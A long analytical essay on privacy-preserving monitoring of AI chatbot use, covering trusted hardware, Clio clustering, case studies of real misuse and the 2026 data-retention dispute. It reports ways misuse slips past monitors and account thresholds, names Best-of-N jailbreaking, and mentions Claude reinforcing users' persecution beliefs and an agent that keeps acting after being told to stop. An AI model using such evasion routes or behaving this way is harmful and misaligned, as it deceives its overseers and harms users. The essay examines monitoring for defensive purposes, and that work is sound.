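Google still holds the conversations that go into Urania. Each user's device could add noise before sending anything, so that nobody had to trust Google. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) points out that this requires excessive noise. If a million devices each added Laplace noise with ε = 1 to their own answer, the total would typically be off by about 1,400, compared with about 1.4 if a trusted party added the noise once.

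A trusted execution environment can stand in for the trusted party. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read the data or alter the program. It also proves what code it is running, a process called attestation, by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the loaded code and signing it with the chip's secret key. A user's device can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published code. Meta's PAPAYA system works similarly, and *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains that outsiders can audit the code and its hash before the analysis begins.

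*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes Google's version, which the company uses in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises speech. The system covers some transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in sealed hardware. It checks that the service is running the expected code and that a public log lists that code. It then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which specifies the programs that may process the transcript, the values of ε and δ, and how many times the transcript may contribute to results. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that match the policy.

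Inside the sealed hardware, Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model, assigns the transcript to a topic. Another program counts the topics and adds noise, and only the noisy counts leave. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon gives the example of a voice note containing a name, a policy number and a phone number, which is counted only as a "reminder". A rare topic, such as an encounter with an alien, never leaves the hardware.

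The key service also tracks the privacy budget and stores this record alongside the decryption keys (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). If Google restarted the service to wipe the record and reuse the budget, it would also lose the keys and could no longer decrypt the data.

From this, Recorder's developers learn whether people mainly record reminders, notes to themselves or business meetings. Lagzdin and Ramage say a model in the sealed hardware could also grade the app's summaries. The medical-records company could use the same design to count how often its summaries leave out an allergy, without any outsider reading a patient's notes. The count would include only the omissions the grading model detected, and nobody could open the files to check for others.

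Scale is a problem for now. According to Tandon's slides from June 2026, Google's production system runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, and handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. A chatbot service with 200 million conversations a week would need about 2,000 batches each week to cover them. Google plans to support AI chips, which would allow larger models and private clustering of the kind Urania uses.

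### What users still take on trust

Google calls these insights "provably private", but Lagzdin and Ramage say the proof is "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs" (trusted execution environments). In one serious attack, called TEE.fail, someone with physical access to a server probes the connection between its processor and memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), this can extract a key that Intel's chips use for attestation, and it reopens a way of inferring data from the encrypted memory of AMD's chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the AMD technology that Google uses for Recorder, also lists Battering RAM, a low-cost attack on the memory connection.

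These attacks require physical access, which the operator of a data centre has. They matter more here than they would if the hardware only had to keep out outside hackers, because it is supposed to protect users from the operator.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker could make a machine running any code appear to be running the approved code. Cheu and colleagues name AMD's technology but not the processor generation, so it is unclear whether this attack would work on Google's system.

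Even with perfect hardware, users would have to trust several parties. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip manufacturer does not collude with Google. They also acknowledge that an observer might learn something from the length of the encrypted data, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use, and that nobody can verify that Google deletes uploads on schedule. The proof covers only data that enters this system, so users must also trust Google, which writes the app, not to make it send a second copy elsewhere.

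It is also unclear whether the guarantee covers each user or only each upload. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder results as having "user-level ε = 1", and Tandon repeats this. But Cheu and colleagues say that the system protects a single upload, and that protecting each user requires careful scheduling of uploads. Both could be true if each phone uploaded only once in the relevant period, but a user whose phone uploaded every week would have a weaker guarantee. Google is working on a version that combines a user's uploads before adding noise.

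Users also can't see what Google asks about their transcripts. The access policy fixes the privacy settings but not the model's instructions, because the mathematical guarantee holds whatever Google asks. Google could ask whether a transcript mentions an illness or a political party, though it would receive only noisy totals. This protects individuals, but someone who agreed to help improve an app might still object to helping with a political survey.

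By the working definition, this is monitoring rather than surveillance, because Google cannot tie the results to a person. For the same reason, Google can't use the results to stop a particular person. If a fraud ring grew to thirty accounts and its topic passed the threshold, the developer would know that the scheme existed but not which accounts to close. To find those accounts, it would have to build a classifier for the new scheme and run it on incoming conversations.

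## When aggregate patterns reveal misuse and when they miss it

A developer can build a classifier for a new scheme only after somebody has noticed the scheme. Anyone who wants to leave the noticing to aggregate insight, with nobody looking at individual accounts, has to accept three premises:

1. Misuse is frequent enough to form a group.
2. It looks different from ordinary use.
3. It passes through data that the developer may analyse.

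A developer who studies groups of conversations should notice a kind of misuse that meets all three conditions, but misuse that fails any of them can stay hidden however good the clustering is. Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's safety staff, who by 2024 were using Clio to look for abuse.

### Spam, elections and faulty classifiers

In September 2024, Clio grouped many requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic into one cluster. Tamkin and colleagues report that no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But the requests came from many accounts, and staff investigated and found an automated network producing spam, which they removed. In another large cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban a user for a single violation of this kind, but it banned these accounts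 because they were coordinated.

Both cases suited Clio because the abuse was repetitive, plentiful and on Anthropic's own app. Clio also groups conversations by meaning, so it caught some variations that a search for matching text would have missed.

However, Anthropic's staff used more than aggregates. Safety runs of Clio drop both the privacy check on summaries and the minimum group sizes, and a few authorised people can read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. The spam and role-play clusters were large and involved many accounts, so they would probably have appeared under the ordinary privacy rules too, but staff still needed to know which accounts were involved to confirm the coordination and stop it. In a third case, heavy traffic from "several accounts" led Anthropic to people reselling access to Claude. So few accounts might not have met the usual minimum.

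Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected trouble but didn't know what kind. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It used Claude to pick out the conversations where this happened, and staff studied the clusters to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Before that year's US elections, they did the same with conversations about politics and voting. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. After seeing others, staff ran Clio again, read some conversations and banned a number of accounts.

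Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules already prohibited, such as writing campaign material. The exercise is good evidence that clusters can reveal a known kind of misuse on a chosen topic, but weaker evidence that they can reveal an unknown kind. Choosing the topic first also doesn't help developers find misuse outside it.

Checking classifiers is the safety use of aggregate patterns that depends least on user accounts. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning a random sample of conversations were, from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged it. The two broadly agreed (the correlation was 0.71), and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to mistakes by the classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs are full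 of personal details, and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed sexually explicit text when users asked Claude to translate it, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster about role play without limits on sensitive themes.

A developer can correct such errors without knowing who wrote anything. But the comparison uses Claude's ratings as the standard, so it can't reveal misuse that looks harmless to both Claude and the classifiers. For example, a scammer's polite letter to a tenant about a new bank account would probably get the lowest rating from Claude and no flag from a classifier.

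### A harm spread thinly over many users

Some harms come from the model's own behaviour, so there is no misbehaving user to find. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to hand their moral judgements to Claude, or lead them to let Claude make decisions that should reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the user ended up worse off.

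One study examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe" and described the worrying behaviour. Clio's method then grouped the descriptions.

About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. On a chatbot service with 200 million conversations a week, that rate would mean 152,000 cases, 380 times the fraud ring's 400. In some clusters, Claude had emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it had written users' romantic messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential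 for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The most useful findings are ones that nobody could get from reading a single conversation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received approving ratings more often than average. Developers use people's ratings to train models, so they could end up rewarding the behaviour. The share of rated conversations with such potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

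Aggregate insight is well suited to this problem because the developer can respond by changing the model. It doesn't have to identify users, so it can monitor use without surveilling them.

The study is less convincing as an example of discovering a harm nobody suspected. Sharma and colleagues wrote their scales in advance, after anecdotal reports of delusions and dependence, and then used clustering to find the forms these harms took. Their main accuracy measure is also easy to score well on. Over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

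Each conversation also counted separately. Someone who asked Claude every night for a month whether their colleagues were spying on them would appear as 30 unrelated conversations, perhaps none of them severe. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, argues that psychological harm may build up over repeated interactions. Its detectors look for eight behaviours in a model's replies, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company, so that a developer can add up the signals over time. The best version found an average of 76% of the cases a human had labelled, across the eight behaviours. But adding up one person's signals requires linking their conversations, which makes the data more sensitive.

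### Two conversations in a million

The fraud ring is much rarer, accounting for 400 of the service's 200 million weekly conversations. A random sample of one million conversations would contain about two of the ring's, and roughly one such sample in seven would contain none. The developer would need to sample 25 million conversations to expect 50 from the ring.

The developer could analyse every conversation instead. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, that would cost just under $100,000 a week, which a company of this size could afford. But if Clio sorted 200 million conversations into 10,000 clusters, the average cluster would contain 20,000, and the ring's conversations would make up 2% of one cluster. Clio writes each cluster summary from 50 conversations, so only about one of the 50 would come from the ring.

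A classifier can improve the odds by removing most of the ordinary conversations before the clustering. Suppose an existing fraud classifier flags 90% of the ring's conversations and 0.1% of everyone else's:

flagged from the ring = 0.9 × 400 = 360

flagged from everyone else = 0.001 × 199,999,600 ≈ 200,000

The ring's share has risen 900-fold, from two in a million to almost two in a thousand. If its letters form a cluster, the 360 conversations are well above a minimum of 50. But they come from only ten accounts, so a rule that required 20 accounts would discard the cluster, and the noisy threshold of a differentially private system with ε = 1 would hide it more than 99% of the time.

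The developer could waive the account minimum for flagged conversations, much as Anthropic does in its safety runs. This would expose the ring, but 99.8% of the flagged conversations belong to other people, who would lose the same protection. Whether that is justified depends largely on who may see the results and what they may do with them.

A minimum number of accounts also makes misuse from one account harder to notice than the same misuse spread over many. If the ring spread its 400 conversations over 400 accounts, it would pass the minimum, but a criminal with one busy account never would. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile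 networks.

The severity of misuse has little to do with how many accounts take part, so a rule based only on that count will hide some of the worst cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful" for rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

### Misuse that reads like office work

The example assumed, in the developer's favor, that a fraud classifier could distinguish the ring's letters from genuine ones. Suppose property managers request 5,000 genuine letters about new bank details in the same week, each from a different account. A classifier that judges only the text would flag 90% of these too, or 4,500 letters. The resulting cluster would contain 4,860 letters, about 7% of them from the ring. It could be accurately summarized as people telling tenants about a change of bank account, which would give an analyst little reason to look further.

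Each of the ring's ten accounts has 36 flagged letters in a week, while a typical property manager has one. A developer could show this difference in an aggregate by counting how many accounts wrote one letter, how many wrote two, and so on. The ten accounts with 36 letters each would stand out, but an account minimum of 20 would remove them from the table.

People who run influence operations produce a lot of ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation whose accounts OpenAI had banned. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and that in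 most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees, who seem not to have known whom they were working for.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian operation used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. An article under a false name can read exactly like one under a real name. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence operation whose accounts used ChatGPT to polish work reports and format data for worksheets.

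Someone reading one of these work reports could learn a lot, because operators tend to describe their deceptions to their superiors. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's findings provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A cluster summary would probably show only that people write progress reports for their managers. Clio's privacy rules remove even more detail, since Claude must leave out all proper nouns when it describes a conversation. In Anthropic's investigation of three Iranian influence operations, the operators hid their location when they signed up but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Those names helped identify the operators, but Clio's ordinary summaries would have omitted them.

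In a few of Anthropic's cases, the text showed almost no sign of misuse. A Russian procurement manager was evading European trade controls, but Anthropic says each request for a quote or a supplier seemed mundane. Another operation ran a network of dating apps presented as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for it, using more than 4,700 fake personas, to at least 25,000 real people. The deception was not visible in any single exchange because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app.

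Aggregation might still help with the dating apps, since thousands of characters with similar instructions form a conspicuous group. It might also help detect operations like that of a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news in batches of identical size. As with the search-engine spam in 2024, the repetition can look suspicious even if each conversation looks normal.

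Repetition is common in honest work too. In Kenya, one operator had Claude write batches of exactly 50 political posts that were meant to look like the views of ordinary citizens, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. A clustering system would find the template, but someone would have to look at the account to learn whether it belonged to a political operation, an advertising agency, or both, as in this case.

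### Work split between several companies

A developer can analyse only the conversations that it receives and is allowed to examine. The dating-app network used Claude for its characters, another developer's small model to suggest replies for the real people it employed, and an image model for profile pictures. None of the models' developers could see the whole operation from its own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operators who appeared to use several AI models, and the 2026 report of the same name adds that they may use different models at different stages of their work.

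Better safeguards can move misuse to places a developer can't see. In 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that let virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service use AI models. The platform sent some traffic through a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content, and the platform's developers had it send another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In Anthropic's statistics, this could look like a fall in dangerous requests. Clio's safety runs also exclude trusted organisations with ZDR agreements, so a developer has to monitor their traffic in other ways.

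The data that developers do receive can be misleading. Several groups in Anthropic's report used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared to come from those customers. One person ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. An analysis of use by type of customer would have counted the attacks as the owners' ordinary activity.

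Developers may see an operation before it starts, which gives them an advantage over everyone else. Social media companies usually notice an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see people choosing the targets and writing the material. After the campaign begins, Anthropic has to rely on outside research and public reporting to find out whether anyone believed the posts.

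By then a ban may achieve little. The surveillance platform in Mali ran on local AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account of the person who built it.

### How developers found real operations

The best test of the argument would be how developers noticed the operations they have stopped. Anthropic says much more about what the operators did than about how it first noticed them. The table covers a selection of its September 2026 cases and an earlier espionage campaign from its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

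| Operation | First lead |
|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 targets, reported in November 2025 | "Suspicious activity" in mid-September 2025 |
| Espionage against about 50 organisations | Not stated |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Outside tip, from investigators who track the Wagner Group |
| Political posts in Kenya | Outside tip, from OpenAI |
| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | "Internal detections", with no further detail |
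| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | "Internal detections", with no further detail |
| Three Iranian influence operations | "Internal investigations", with no further detail |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | "Internal investigations", with no further detail |
| French advertising company's fake news websites | Continuing investigations into influence operations in the region |
| Grant application for research on enhancing a virus | A classifier blocked the request |
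| Rival labs training their models on Claude's answers | Account data and classifiers, as a general method; not stated for each lab |
| Dating apps | Not stated |
| Phone-surveillance platform in Mali | Not stated |
| Russian procurement despite European trade controls | Not stated |

The phrase "suspicious activity" comes from Anthropic's announcement, as Fortune (2025) reported it. It could mean a classifier flag, an odd pattern of account use or a cluster, so the case doesn't show whether aggregate patterns reveal misuse or miss it.

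The campaign against about 50 organisations shows the most frustrating gap in aggregate analysis. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, used Claude to attempt break-ins, search security products for unknown flaws and gather intelligence on foreign governments. They took student records from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Groups of AI agents ran for long periods without supervision, so they must have generated a great deal of traffic. But few people were behind it, and much of the work would have resembled legitimate security research. Anthropic's classifiers had also wrongly flagged security-related programming in 2024, so an analyst might reasonably have taken a cluster of it for another false alarm.

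Two of the leads came from people who could see something Anthropic couldn't. The investigators who tipped it off about the Central African Republic had been studying the radio station and its links to Wagner. OpenAI had noticed operators returning to its own service in Kenya. No analysis of Claude conversations could replace such tips, which depend on companies and researchers being willing to share what they know.

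The virus case shows most clearly that a single request can reveal misuse. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Although the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, Anthropic investigated because the application showed that the work would take place at a military research institute. The investigation led it to the platform serving dozens of life scientists. A minimum group size would have removed the request from the results, and without its text nobody would have known about the institute.

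At the other extreme, misuse by rival labs can be frequent enough to pass any threshold. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, which it says used Claude's written reasoning to train its own models. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day. Even so, Anthropic says it looks for such campaigns through irregular account data and purpose-built classifiers, then tries to attribute a whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one.

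Patterns can also appear outside the conversations. Anthropic found a French advertising company that had used Claude to supply about 70 fake news websites. The sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic saw as a sign of coordination, although it attributes the discovery of the account to continuing investigations in the region. These public articles provided some of the evidence that a clustering system would search private chats for.

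Anthropic has also combined the two approaches by choosing a set of users first, then looking for patterns among them. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Starting with a smaller population makes rare activity easier to see, but it also means examining many scientists because of where they work.

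Anthropic concludes that safe access for biology will require information about accounts and institutions, and some data retention. The virus case supports this conclusion, although a company that wants to keep more data has an interest in reaching it.

The number of leads in the table that came from clusters is not good evidence that clusters rarely help. Anthropic selected the cases for being notable and new, and "internal detections" or "internal investigations" may include Clio. A developer also has good reason to keep quiet about a method that still works. Most importantly, the cases include only operations that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how many went unnoticed.

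Developers could test how well aggregate analysis detects misuse by trying it on operations they have already stopped. They would mix the banned accounts' conversations back into traffic from the same weeks, run the analysis with its usual privacy rules, and give the summaries to analysts who did not know which operations to look for. The share of operations the analysts noticed would be a fair estimate of how much misuse aggregates can reveal without a classifier, an account record or a tip, at least for the kinds of misuse developers already know how to catch.

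## Detecting misuse across requests in data the customer keeps

Developers could run that test only on stored conversations. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer checks each request as it arrives and keeps nothing to review later. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic built systems that look for misuse across many requests without showing the text to their staff. The text stays in the customer's storage or under the customer's encryption keys. The systems produce a safety signal, a limited alert that might give a category and a severity but not the conversation that caused it.

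### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks a model about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. People who defend networks routinely ask both questions, so a classifier that blocked either one would mostly get in their way.

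The questions are stronger evidence when someone sees them together. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers make each of four kinds of request ten times as often as other people do. If the requests are otherwise independent, the odds multiply:

odds that the account is an attacker's = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1

The chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.1% after one request and about 50% after all four. With real evidence, the chance would rise more slowly, because a hired security tester might also make all four requests. But if a system discards each request before the next one arrives, its estimate never rises above 0.1%.

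Attackers can also exploit a system that doesn't remember earlier requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Anyone who saw all 300 requests together would recognise the attack.

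The same problem affects AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. If the instruction and the later action are in different requests, neither looks wrong by itself.

A developer could keep only the labels that its classifiers assign, as Anthropic did under its older ZDR terms. This might be enough to catch Best-of-N jailbreaking, since the classifiers would label many of the 300 variations. But they might not label either of Houze's two questions, and a developer that later builds a better classifier can't run it on old labels. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The 2026 dispute was about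 who should keep that information.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, then Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, be kept for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The rule applied on every platform, including the big cloud services, and overrode customers' zero data retention (ZDR) agreements for these models. It changed nothing for consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

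Under Anthropic's original policy, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open one, using tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

In the current version, Anthropic keeps the approved reviewers and the log but otherwise promises less. The text allows human review through "a controlled access path" and mentions flagged content only as an example of when that might happen. It no longer includes the sentence about tools that prevent copying. What Anthropic's reviewers do in practice may not have changed.

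The rollout on Amazon's Bedrock service was confusing. Some customers enabled a setting called "provider_data_share". The name suggests that Anthropic would receive their data, but Anthropic's policy was that retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models because of a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had enabled the setting to restore their default of zero retention. The models and the retention rule later returned.

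In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. The company still considered retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

### What customers objected to

Most of what outsiders know about the objections comes from Anthropic's own account, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which may understate them. Anthropic says businesses generally understood the security argument, but many had difficulty with the rule, particularly in regulated industries.

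One objection was that when a business lets another company store sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. The medical-records company would have had to tell every clinic that Anthropic would hold patients' notes for a month, though its clinics had insisted that no outsider store them.

Customers also objected to Anthropic's reviewers. Many accepted human review of what an automated system flags, but wanted their own employees to do it. The law often restricts who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and these customers already have staff with the right training and clearance.

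Banks were also concerned about whether the automated monitoring would satisfy their regulators. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks spent months with Anthropic working out who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

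### Two alternatives within two weeks

OpenAI acted first, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. This automated system searches related interactions for patterns of misuse and gives OpenAI's staff only a limited signal. OpenAI presented it as a way to keep offering zero data retention, and pointed out that other companies had required customers to accept retention for some recent models. Axios reported that the system was for eligible business and API customers, not consumer ChatGPT plans.

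Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. It also relies on automated monitoring, but it stores the text in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had previewed it on CNBC the week before as a way to keep the data of Salesforce's customers private. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

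The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR) in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to customers' internal applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. On Bedrock, the arrangement runs until 31 December 2026.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. For some months, the companies that had objected most strongly could use the models without the protection that Anthropic had called necessary. Misuse could still come through these large companies, since Anthropic itself cites the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason for monitoring. However, Anthropic kept running its per-request classifiers and enforcement on this traffic, and it can withdraw the arrangement if customers misuse it. It may have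 decided that a temporary gap was better than losing the customers.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public beta by 25 November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers can use it through Anthropic, AWS or Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft's cloud is planned.

### One alert in each system

Suppose a thief steals the access key that the medical-records company uses to reach its model, and hides three requests among the doctors'. On Monday the thief asks about a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software. On Wednesday the thief asks which security tools would detect a new administrator account, and on Friday asks for a script that copies a database. The classifier checks each request separately and allows all three.

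If the model is OpenAI's, the company has already set up storage that it controls, because OpenAI requires this for ZDR with Private Safety Processing. The prompts and responses stay there. An automated system examines the three requests together and raises an alert. The company receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, perhaps "cyber attack, high", and use these to decide whether to act against the account.

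The company's security team searches its own records, finds that no doctor sent the requests, and cancels the key. If OpenAI has already suspended the account, the company can choose to share the three requests to show that it was the victim.

If the model is Claude, the text goes to the company's storage, and Anthropic calls it "Sealed Safety Data". Automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the window, but if it were three days, Monday's request would have dropped out by Friday.

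The system then creates a Safety Case, which the security team can fetch from its storage or through an API and add to the software that collects its other security alerts. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team still has to find the thief's requests in the company's records. If the company had bought Claude through Bedrock, AWS would have run the checks and the data would have stayed within AWS.

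It is less clear what Anthropic learns. Its announcement describes alerts going directly to the customer and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. But Anthropic still enforces its usage policy on all traffic, which would be difficult if it knew nothing about which accounts had violated the policy.

The table compares these systems with ordinary 30-day retention. It shows Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every part switched on, though customers can switch on each part separately.

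| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google's platform | The customer | The customer | OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys? | Whoever stores the content; eligible customers can use their own | The customer | Not specified, but the customer controls the storage | The customer, according to the August preview |
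| What runs the analysis? | Automated systems, then reviewers for some content | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud provider | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who receives the alert? | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief |
| What does the developer learn? | What the flagged text says, if it holds the data | Not specified | Category and severity | Category and severity |
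| May the developer's staff read it? | Yes, approved reviewers | No | Only what the customer shares | Only what the customer shares or the law requires |
| Main exceptions | Longer storage for flagged text and legal duties | Legal duties; possibly flagged text | Child abuse images; Safety Retention | Child abuse images; legal duties |

Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off) applies when OpenAI decides that a particular customer may not use a particular model with ZDR. OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs itself, and humans review them only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, the stricter option for severe risks, OpenAI's staff can read what classifiers flag. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before imposing either option.

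Under every option, OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images because US law requires it to report them. AWS also stores and reviews such images on Bedrock.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify whether its two-year exception for flagged text applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. A customer would need to settle in its contract whether the exception applies.

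Anthropic charges nothing extra for the arrangement, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic doesn't accept batches of requests or run sessions on its hosted agent service. A customer that uses its own encryption key also loses access to structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format, on the most capable models. The medical-records company might have used them to make sure that every summary had a line for allergies.

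### Whether this is still zero retention

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should find out where the service stores it, for how long, and what it will do with it. The term "zero data retention" describes only how long the developer stores the data. It is accurate when the customer stores the text, but it would not be accurate for Private Retention, and OpenAI sensibly uses a different name for that in its documentation.

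But both new systems require the customer to keep text that nobody had to keep before. Under the original form of ZDR, the medical-records company could have discarded each prompt as soon as the summary came back. With either new system, it holds a searchable collection of prompts and answers that hackers can steal. ZDR customers escaped the preservation order in the New York Times case, but a court could now order such a customer to preserve and hand over its own collection.

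The promises also mainly concern human access to the content. OpenAI promises that its "personnel" will not have access to it, and Anthropic promises that none of its employees will need to review it. Software run by the developer or the cloud provider still has to read the text to find patterns.

Customer-held keys do not prevent this. The key is usually stored in a key service, and the monitoring software sends the service requests to decrypt the data. The customer can see these requests in a log and can withdraw permission, which protects against an employee who tries to open the files. But while the permission lasts, the software can read everything. The log would show that the software had opened the files, but not what it had searched for.

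A developer could use sealed hardware to prove which program reads the text, as Google does for its Recorder app. Neither company mentions this in its announcement, so customers have to rely on contracts and audits for assurance that the software looks for cyber attacks and not, say, business plans.

An alert that contains only a category and a severity level limits how much could leak. With eight categories and four levels, for example, an alert could take 32 forms and would carry at most five bits of information, far too little for a patient's file. But even a short label can be sensitive. "Prescription fraud, high" attached to the account of a clinic with two doctors reveals a good deal about both of them.

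Both systems are surveillance under the working definition, because they tie a finding to a customer's account and can lead to action against it. The checks under the original ZDR were also surveillance, though they examined each request separately. The new systems expose less text to the developer than 30-day retention does, but more text to automated analysis than the original ZDR did.

The companies have given little evidence that the systems detect misuse, and neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The argument for looking across requests is sound, but nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the software finds an attack spread across three requests in a month of doctors' notes.

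### When the customer is the attacker

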